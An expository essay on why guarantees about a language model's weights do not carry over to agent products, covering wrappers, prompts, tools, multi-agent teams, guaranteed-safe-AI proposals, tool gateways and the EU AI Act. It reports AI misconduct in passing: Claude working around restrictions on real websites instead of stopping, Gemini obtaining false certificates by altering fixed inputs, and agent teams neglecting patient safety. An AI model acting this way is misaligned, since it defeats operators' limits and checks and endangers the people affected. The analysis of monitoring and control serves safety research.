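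There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, so the loop can produce only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 at temperature zero and got the right reply every time. With enough memory, this loop can therefore carry out any computation without changing the weights.

Suppose the wrapper deletes a database in response to the machine's halting instruction. The system then deletes the database exactly when the computation on the tape finishes, and no procedure can tell for every starting tape whether that will happen. Only the stored data varies here, while the weights, prompts and wrapper are fixed, unlike in the proof of Rice's theorem, where the programs vary. Checking can settle every question about the 29 replies, as described in step 2, but it can't settle every question about the system.

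Real memory is finite. A system with one gigabyte of storage has at most $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ stored states, so a complete check is again possible in principle, though nobody could finish it. The same is true of any laptop, yet engineers still prove properties of particular programs.

### The exact conditions

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) specifies what such a loop needs. One transformer determines whether to continue and another carries out the next step, although a single transformer with suitable prompts can do both. Four simple tools check for the end, fetch material from memory, write results back and extract the answer. Each tool runs in time proportional to the length of its input, and the same tools work for every Turing machine.

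They prove that for any Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that gives the same outputs. Its transformers have a constant number of layers and finite precision, which needs to grow only in proportion to $\ln|Q|$ for a machine with $|Q|$ states. If the machine takes $t$ steps, the loop runs at most $t+1$ times, and the memory it needs grows in proportion to $t$ plus the length of the input. The proof constructs new networks for each Turing machine, but applying it to a universal machine gives fixed networks that can run every program.

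A single transformer with fixed precision can't do this, even if it writes out long reasoning. Each "+ 1" added to a sum changes the answer, but in a long enough text the position encodings start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Like Li and Cotterell's theorem, this result excludes much less within a real context window. Qiao and colleagues also prove that, even with exact arithmetic, changing one earlier token in a text of $n$ tokens moves the final scores of a network with $L$ layers by at most

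$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the network. For 61 layers, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this limit only begins to shrink beyond about $10^{26}$ tokens, so it has no practical effect there.

What the system can compute also depends on how the wrapper treats old text. Cui and colleagues analyse a wrapper that replaces text with a short summary whenever the window fills up. The system can then remember only a fixed amount, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton and can't, for example, check whether two arbitrarily long passages are identical. Another wrapper they analyse keeps all the text in a queue, removing one token from the front for each token the model adds at the end. The text never gets longer than the input, so the memory is proportional to the input's length. If the model can add two tokens in one step, the text can grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language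 Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model can then carry out any computation without a separate memory.

| What the wrapper does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a short summary | Only what a finite automaton can |
| Keeps a queue and adds one token per step | Anything that needs memory proportional to the input |
| Keeps a queue and adds up to two tokens per step | Anything computable |
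| Reads and writes an external memory | Anything computable |

The last three rows also require a suitable model. Coding assistants such as Claude Code can summarise old text. They can also write files, which gives them an external memory.

These theorems would mean little if the system's universality came from the wrapper. Cui and colleagues point out that if the wrapper can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model is. Schuurmans avoids this by limiting the wrapper to text matching and simple counting, while Qiao and colleagues keep the tools simple and the same for every machine.

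### How far a prompt can program the model

If a developer fixes the system prompt $p$, the model becomes a function of the user's text $x$:

$$f_p(x) = M(p, x).$$

Changing the system prompt changes the function the product computes, even though the weights stay the same, so its certificate has to specify the prompt or cover every possible prompt.

In theory, these functions can differ as much as programs do. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one transformer and proves that for every computable function there is a prompt that makes the transformer compute it. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes, written in a small language with seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the symbol is 0, jump if it is 1, and halt. The transformer writes down each step as it executes the program, and uses the earlier steps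 to determine what is on the tapes.

Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, precision that increases with the length of the text, and attention to everything written so far. Cui and colleagues object that this describes a series of ever larger models, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. Qiu and colleagues also designed their transformer by hand, so their theorem doesn't show that anyone can program a trained chatbot this way.

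There is even a proven limit on what prompts can do. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, shows that a prompt can't change the learned attention pattern over the user's text. In a single attention layer, this follows from the formula for the shares. If the user's tokens $i$ and $j$ have keys $k_i$ and $k_j$, the ratio of their shares is

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i - q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

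The prompt takes some attention away from the user's text, but every user token loses the same fraction, so the relative attention among those tokens doesn't change. The prompt can therefore only add a bias to the layer's output, though this can be enough to bring out a skill that the model learned in training.

Petrov also proves that changing only the prompt can make a suitable transformer approximate any function in a broad class. The two results are compatible because the second construction uses attention to the prompt to approximate the function. But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that earlier proofs of this kind use artificial weights that make prompting easy. Many of these proofs also use soft prompts, arbitrary vectors in place of tokens, which users can't supply by typing text. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*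 (2026), for example, studies soft prompts because they are easier to treat mathematically.

So it is unclear how freely an ordinary prompt can program a commercial model. But Schuurmans needed only 29 reliable replies from a 2022 model to build a universal computer, so a product could be computationally universal even if its model follows complicated prompts poorly.

### A verified processor running unverified programs

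Schuurmans compares the model to a computer's processor and the external memory to its RAM. Engineers can prove that a processor executes every instruction as its manual specifies. The proof holds whatever program is running, but it doesn't show that a payroll program pays the right people or that a downloaded program isn't a virus. If a model is like a processor, a certificate for it would leave similar questions about the product unanswered.

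Some differences between a language model and a processor make certification harder. A processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction does, but no manual does this for instructions in English. Schuurmans couldn't get the model to follow "if-then-else" instructions reliably and had to rewrite them all as "if-then". Some other models failed altogether. A processor can also mark part of its memory as data that it won't execute, while a language model receives instructions and data in the same string of tokens, so a sentence on a web page can act as a command.

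Another difference supports step 5. A processor runs whatever program it is given, including a virus, while training can give a model tendencies that persist across many tasks, such as refusing to write viruses. A certificate that a model refuses to write viruses on every possible prompt would therefore cover such a tendency, which no proof about a processor does.

### When a property of each call extends to the whole run

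Defenders of step 5 can reply that each round of the loop still calls the same function. If $M$ has a property on every input, the wrapper can't build a prompt on which the property fails. This is correct for properties of single replies. For example, if a proof shows that $M$ never gives a certain token a probability above one in a thousand, that bound holds in every round of every loop.

Properties of the whole run need an argument by induction. Let $I(s)$ be a statement about the store, for example that it contains no customer's password. It stays true for the whole run if it is true at the start and every round preserves it:

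$$I(s) \;\Rightarrow\; I\big(U(s, M(B(s)), o)\big) \quad \text{for every possible tool result } o.$$

Proving this requires facts about the wrapper and the tools as well as the model. If a tool can return a password and $U$ stores it, the property can fail even when the model is perfect.

Schuurmans's proof is an induction of this kind, extending a property of each call to the whole sequence. The loop and the Turing machine match at the start, and each of the 29 replies preserves the match, so they match at every step. But even complete knowledge of every call gives no general way to predict whether the run will end.

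Other properties change as calls accumulate. Even if no single reply can transfer more than $100, a thousand replies can transfer $100,000. A run can also waste a limited resource that no single command uses up. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which an agent can query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used up most of these queries with a script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

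Failure probabilities also add up across calls. If each call fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happened before it, then $n$ calls include a failure with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$ and 1,000 calls, this limit is 10%. A certificate from random samples doesn't give such a limit for each call in a loop, because later prompts contain the model's own replies and tool outputs. One unusual reply can put the rest of the run outside the tested distribution.

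A loop can also be more reliable than a single call. Qiao and colleagues gave three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. Each model either answered in one reply or worked in a loop, choosing one operation at a time and writing its result back into the expression. For the model GLM4.5-air, the loop raised accuracy from 73% to 83% overall, and by 35 percentage points on the longest expressions. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because a mistake in any step spoils the answer. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while replies that were cut off or had the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. A tester could not have derived these numbers from the model's single-reply accuracy alone.

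### Changed behaviour with unchanged weights

Benchmark results show how much the wrapper matters. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In December 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents run from Princeton, compared its own wrapper, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores:

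| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

In a third wrapper, Opus 4.5 scored 33%, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Correcting grading errors later raised its score with Claude Code to 95%, but the table uses the uncorrected scores. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists only one run for each of these scores, so small differences may be due to chance, though the jump from 42% to 78% is probably too large for that.

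Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, so Claude Code isn't the better wrapper for every model. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions which helped weaker models hinder stronger ones. A score therefore describes a model and a wrapper together, and the same model may be more or less capable in a different wrapper.

A wrapper can also change after release. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. According to Willison's summary in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic found three problems in the wrapper and none in the models. The first was a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers. The second was a bug affecting sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The wrapper was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once,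 but it kept doing so on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third was a new instruction to be less wordy, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the model's code worse.

The problems did not affect customers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. This is good evidence that the weights did not cause them. Anthropic adds that at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

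A single edit to a prompt can change what a chatbot says about politics. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted by IT-Online. Somebody had circumvented xAI's review process for such changes, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder notes in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders inspect a part of the product that the weights file doesn't contain.

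Faults in the serving software are different, because they can change the function itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults from August and September 2025:

- The company's routing sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong servers.
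- A faulty setting sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions.
- A compiler bug affected the step that picks out the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so depended on the batch size and even on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

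Because of the compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. These errors were much larger than the rounding differences that batching causes, so a margin for rounding would not have covered them. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A proof about the intended program would still have been true, but it would not have covered the requests for which the servers ran a different program.

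Tools also determine what a reply can do in the world. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Without internet access, the same replies would not have affected those websites.

### Why teams of agents acted less safely than one

Many products now divide a task among several copies of a model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that used the same weights. In the main experiments, the team had one manager and eight programmers, who could not message each other directly.

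One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The goals conflicted by design, and the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed.

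Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The share was about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 lower with Sonnet 4.6, the two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models lost 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

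Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. They checked whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference was only 4 points among runs that matched on these three behaviours. The agents were mostly staying within their assigned tasks, which is usually what a developer wants from each of them.

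This explanation has some weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours in the transcripts. It had access to each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and give one programmer responsibility for the system's safety and permission to change any file. With every model, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. The specification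 alone raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points. It seems to have made the agents' individual decisions more cautious, but they didn't test more or notice more harm.

The combination worked less well on the recommender task with Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points below a single agent. In another experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams again scored worse than a single agent on an ethics scale, but adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised their scores above the single agent's.

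## Whether guarantees belong to the model, the software around it or its use

Prompts, memory and tools can all change what a product does, so a certificate for the frozen model doesn't automatically cover the product. Step 5 also faces an objection that would hold even if the software around the model changed nothing. Whether an output is safe may depend on facts available to neither the model nor that software, in which case checking both can't show whether the output is safe.

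### The argument that safety is not a model property

Suppose someone asks a model for an email that warns a colleague about a deadline and tells them to open an attachment. The email is ordinary office work if the attachment is a project plan, but phishing if it is malware. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that the model writes the same email in both cases and doesn't need to see the attachment. A developer therefore couldn't stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

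Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information.

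They conclude that defences against misuse mostly belong where attackers use the outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing no matter who wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

The phishing example is the strongest because it depends on information that an attacker can always withhold. The biology example also relies on a claim from 2024 that the dangerous information was already on the internet and the laboratory work was the hard part. As models get better at guiding laboratory work, refusals become more valuable, even if they also turn away some honest researchers.

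Narayanan and Kapoor accept a trade-off like this for intimate images. They originally listed non-consensual ones as an exception to their rule, then corrected themselves, because a model lacks information about whether the person consented. But many developers block all nude images, since this removes much less useful output than blocking all emails would. Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and memorised copyrighted text. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think studying the model makes sense when the concern is people relying too much on its legal or medical advice.

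In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the way people deploy it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. O'Keefe disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the essays' titles suggest, since they don't think aligning models or testing them for misuse is useless.

However, where a developer should intervene is a different question from what a certificate can cover. Training a model to refuse requests for malware may prevent a lot of harm without guaranteeing anything about a product. To test whether a property belongs to the model alone, one can hold the model fixed and change its surroundings. If the property can switch from true to false, it doesn't. "Never gives this token a probability above one in a thousand" passes this test, but "never helps with phishing"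 fails because the same email can be harmless or part of a phishing attack, depending on its attachment.

### Where different properties can be stated

Four properties that a customer might want show how much the answer varies:

| Property | What determines whether it holds | What the guarantee has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply has a given format | The text of the reply | The model, or a wrapper that rejects malformed replies |
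| The model refuses a certain kind of request | The prompt and the reply | The model, for every wording of the request |
| No unauthorised payment | The payment command and the record of who approved it | The wrapper and the payment tool |
| No harm to people | What people and machines do with the output | The whole use, including people outside the product |

The format of a reply is easiest to guarantee in the software around the model. Ordinary code can check whether a reply is, say, a valid date, and discard it if it isn't. This works for any model, although a bad model may leave the user with no reply.

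Refusing a harmful request is a property of the model only once someone has specified which prompts count as that request, including paraphrases and translations. A user can also split the request into parts that are each harmless, so a model can satisfy a specification about single requests and still provide everything the user wanted.

The same command to pay a supplier $200 can be authorised on Monday and unauthorised on Tuesday. A proof about the model therefore can't establish whether the command is authorised unless the prompt always includes the approval record and the record is always genuine. A software wrapper with access to the record can check the command against it directly.

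Whether an output harms people depends on what happens after it leaves the product. A guarantee against harm would need a description of those later events, and one research programme proposes to write such descriptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out this programme in a 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarises it and answers its critics. The AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its outputs first go through an arrangement with three components:

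- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings would respond to a given output.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable.
- A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that an output meets the specification, or that it fails with at most a certain probability.

Suppose an AI proposes to reroute electricity through a grid. The world model predicts how hot each power line could get, and the specification sets a maximum temperature. The proposal goes ahead only if the verifier can prove that the lines would stay below that maximum.

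The world model doesn't have to be exact. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be a set of ways in which the world might respond. For a proposed action $a$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$P_w(\text{specification violated} \mid a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

If the real world behaves like some member of $\mathcal{W}$, the real risk is at most $\varepsilon$. Ammann calls a model that includes the real world's behavior a sound overapproximation. It can be correct without being precise, for example by giving only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. A larger $\mathcal{W}$ is more likely to include the real world, but fewer actions will pass the check.

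None of this requires a proof about the language model. Ammann largely agrees with critics that the weights of large models are intractable, and says the guarantees concern the world model instead. The proposal therefore treats everything the large model produces as an untrusted suggestion. Even a correct suggestion could carry a hidden message to the people who read it. To limit this, Ammann suggests also proving that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

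### What the critics dispute

Two critics have shaped much of the debate. Andrew Dickson wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, which Ammann quotes at length. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson objects that a proof can only be about a simplified representation of the world. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain faults, but not that the lander would land. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because its advocates still have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing specific dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't occur.

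Ammann replies that a conservative model is enough for many purposes. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and its engineers represented the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. This approximation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody had proved a limit on the error. Ammann also wants a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system if they diverge.

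Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on an assumption about the world and the monitor checks that assumption. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in adding that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring helps only if it shows that the assumption has failed before harm occurs, and if a safe fallback exists. Such a fallback often exists for a power grid, whose operator can return to an earlier setting, but not for a pathogen that has been released.

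Dickson also argues that a proof would need detailed data about the initial state of the relevant part of the world. Ammann answers that a model that works with ranges needs only ranges as its starting point. This seems right, though wider starting ranges make the final bound wider.

Dickson takes the advocates to promise a failure rate of zero, and expects guarantees over short periods at best. Ammann denies that they promise zero failures, since a proof can also establish that the risk is at most 1%. Ammann largely accepts the limit to short periods, but a short guarantee can be enough if a simpler controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the system will remain, perhaps for the next two steps, in a state from which the simple controller can recover. If it can't show this, the simple controller takes over immediately. The hard part is finding a simple controller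 that can recover from enough states, which is plausible for an aircraft but much less so for a conversation.

### The specification problem

Someone still has to write down what counts as unsafe, and what they write may differ from what people meant. The DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, became the standard example after Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed safety proofs for it. Hatfield-Dodds understood the proposal as a demand to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, and estimated that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

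The defenders respond by proposing narrower specifications. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a virus's genes encode could help it enter a human cell. This requires modeling pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The check would wrongly block some gene therapies, and it covers only infection, so a sequence could pass and still encode a poison.

Omohundro, also in a comment under Ammann's post, says he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to judge safety. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to prove, because it only involves comparing sequences. But the board is then responsible for getting the biology right, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

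A safety specification is easier to write when it demands less. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally, but that it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other scientifically well-understood areas. Ammann adds that other approaches have the same gap between intention and rule, and that outsiders can at least examine an explicit specification.

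Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest complaint is that advocates retreat to well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Omohundro's defence, for example, is that a complex system without a safety proof is probably unsafe because a powerful AI will find and exploit any weakness. If so, proofs are more valuable, but this doesn't make them easier to find.

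The defenders' best answer is that narrow guarantees can still limit general AI. If computers, power stations and DNA synthesisers can resist any AI attack, a dangerous AI has fewer ways to cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great but doesn't consider it an AI safety agenda. He also doubts that people will settle for AI that only answers formal problems. A user could turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action as a series of robot commands. Omohundro agrees that this is trivial to do and concludes that the infrastructure has to be secure against agents.

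### Where the programme stands in 2026

In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the position paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research funding agency, was paying for several projects that would test it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was funding a modelling language that could represent different kinds of uncertainty.

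The programme's prediction that AI would help with proofs has since come true. AI systems now write difficult computer-checked proofs, which removes much of the labour from the verifier's part of the work. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help with world models and specifications only when it was too late. Progress on proofs does little to settle the dispute about the world model and the specification, since a proof checker takes both as given.

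Some working systems also use this basic pattern, in which an untrusted model proposes actions and separate software decides whether to allow them. These systems are much smaller than an electrical grid, and most restrict actions without predicting their consequences.

### Fixed rules for tool calls

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, January 2026) argues for controlling agents with fixed rules that run outside them. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services and describes the company's own product. The agent runs in an isolated environment that blocks all network traffic except through one gateway. Every tool call goes through the gateway, which allows only calls that satisfy the operator's rules.

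For example, the rules might allow one refund per order, for no more than the customer paid. If the orders cost $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{total refunds} \le p_1 + \dots + p_n,$$

whatever the model does. An attacker can take complete control of the model through a malicious prompt without changing this limit. The proof needs no facts about the model, because it covers every reply that any model could give.

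The guarantee depends on the exact rule, though. Brooker's sample rule allows a particular user to issue refunds below 500. By itself, it doesn't limit the number of refunds, so a thousand calls could pay out almost 500,000. To enforce "one refund per order", the gateway or the refund tool also has to record which orders have already been refunded.

The guarantee also requires that the isolation works and that the tools have no unexpected side effects an agent could exploit. If operators write their rules in English and have software translate them into a formal policy language, someone should check the translation. Engineers have much more experience with these ordinary software problems than with the weights of a language model.

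### A gate with machine-checked conditions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds proofs to this approach. Each tool has a condition that must hold before a call and another that must hold afterwards. Before an agent deletes a file, for instance, the gate might check that the file is inside the permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. A proof checked in Lean shows that if every step satisfies its conditions, the whole sequence of actions is safe, as those conditions define safety.

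The paper also reports a test in a small file system. The researchers first planned to trick the agent, which ran on GPT-5, with malicious instructions, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them, so they inserted 18 unsafe commands directly into the agent's work. Without a gate, all 18 went through. A simple list of forbidden patterns stopped 5, and the gate with checked conditions stopped 12. None of the three setups blocked any of the six legitimate commands that deleted or changed files.

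The gate missed its target of stopping at least 95%, but none of the six commands it let through broke a declared rule. Five were deletions within a limit of five per task, and the gate correctly stopped the sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files didn't mention age. The proof was correct, but the rules were incomplete. An operator could read the log, see which rule was missing and add it, which is an advantage over a failure inside a neural network. But the operator learned of the gap only because someone had thought to try those commands.

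### Calculating the certified value outside the model

A separate checker doesn't help if the model can influence what it checks. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, demonstrate this with pairs of black holes. The chirp mass $M$ of a pair, a quantity that physicists measure from gravitational waves, satisfies

$$M^5 = \frac{(m_1 m_2)^3}{m_1+m_2},$$

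where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two black holes.

In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that the masses of two black holes were fixed at 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun and was asked to verify a chirp mass of 50. The true value is 28.1, so the correct response was to refuse. However, the model could satisfy the checker by submitting other masses. Two black holes of 57.4 solar masses each, for example, have a chirp mass of 50. The checker's arithmetic would be correct, but the certificate would be for the wrong pair. On three goals of this kind, the model obtained false certificates in 10 of 15 trials.

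The improved design makes the masses in the goal read-only. The model can change only the quantities that the goal leaves open, and a separate program calculates the value to be certified. This design issued no false certificates in 80 trials, which covered five areas of physics and engineering, two models and a deliberately introduced software fault.

Treated as a random sample, 80 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3.7%. Vyas and Stoev rightly base their argument on the design instead, since the model has no way to write the certified value. The trials check that they built what they designed. The guarantee still depends on the right numbers entering the read-only fields and on the program's equations. For example, a drug formulation can satisfy the standard theory of how particles clump together and still fail in the laboratory because of forces the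 theory leaves out.

They also measured how often the system certified a design when a valid one existed. It did so for 44 of 50 goals, while the same model without the checker produced a valid design for 26. These are the six that it failed to certify:

| What happened | Goals |
|---|---|
| The model read the rejection of its design and then stalled without a verdict | 3 |
| The run timed out | 2 |
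| The system wrongly declared the goal impossible | 1 |

A verdict of "certified" is therefore sound relative to the equations, but the system isn't complete. Its verdict of "impossible" is weaker, because it means only that several different attempts failed for the same reason. With Llama 3.3 70B, a worse model, the number of certified goals fell to 33, mostly because the model stalled more often. The system produced no false certificates with it.

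The experiment doesn't show that this method would work for most tasks people give language models. Vyas and Stoev wrote all the goals themselves, and every area had equations that a short program could evaluate. For two of the tasks, a simple solver with no language model succeeded on every target they tried. The language model is more useful where nobody has such a solver, but an operator still needs a program that can check whether an answer is good.

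### Harmful actions that the rules permit

A wrapper can enforce only what its rules cover. A refund agent can stay within every limit and still refund a fraudster while turning away an honest customer. An agent with permission to send email can send a phishing message through the approved tool. A gate that blocked every command would satisfy any rule against unsafe commands, so the operator also needs evidence that the product does its job.

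Advice is a particular problem because the harmful action happens outside the gate. Brooker focuses more on what agents do than on what they say. If a medical assistant recommends the wrong dose, its only action is to display text. The wrapper could require a doctor to approve the text, but then the patient's safety depends on the doctor noticing the mistake.

Software can catch some bad advice by comparing it with documents. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* splits an answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved texts support or contradict each one. The software withholds the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. On a public set of questions, this method caught every contradiction the experimenters had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity caught them all only by wrongly blocking 26.6%.

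Lean proves only that the wrapper applies the threshold correctly to the scores it receives. The scores come from another language model, which may misread a document, and the documents themselves may be wrong. The paper offers no proof that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct, because that would require a formal description of the world.

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining limits on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each can fail in different ways. For the refund agent, the rules would guarantee a cap on losses, while training would make the agent less likely to refund fraudsters, though without a guarantee.

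### Arguing that a particular use is safe

Engineers in other industries combine proof, testing and judgement in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to AI. It separates the argument about a general-purpose model, which relies on evaluations and audits, from the argument about the system around it, which covers hazards, backups, monitoring and human oversight.

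One of their examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis. It could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for this during training, but they know to do so only because clinicians have identified the hazard. In this approach, evidence about the model supports the argument for a particular use but doesn't replace it.

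A safety case gives weaker assurance than a proof, since reviewers have to judge whether the argument is convincing. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that they can degenerate into paperwork. But a safety case can cover properties that nobody has formally specified, such as harm to people.

### What EU law assesses

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, also separates models from systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Recital 97 explains that a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one.

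The Act places the duties for models on the company that provides them. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

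For AI systems, the heaviest duties depend on the intended purpose. Systems for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or grading exams generally count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Before putting a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. An organisation that uses the system also has duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. The Act bans some practices, including certain forms of social scoring.

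These rules apply from different dates:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| First bans on particular practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce the duties for models | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for models already on the market before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
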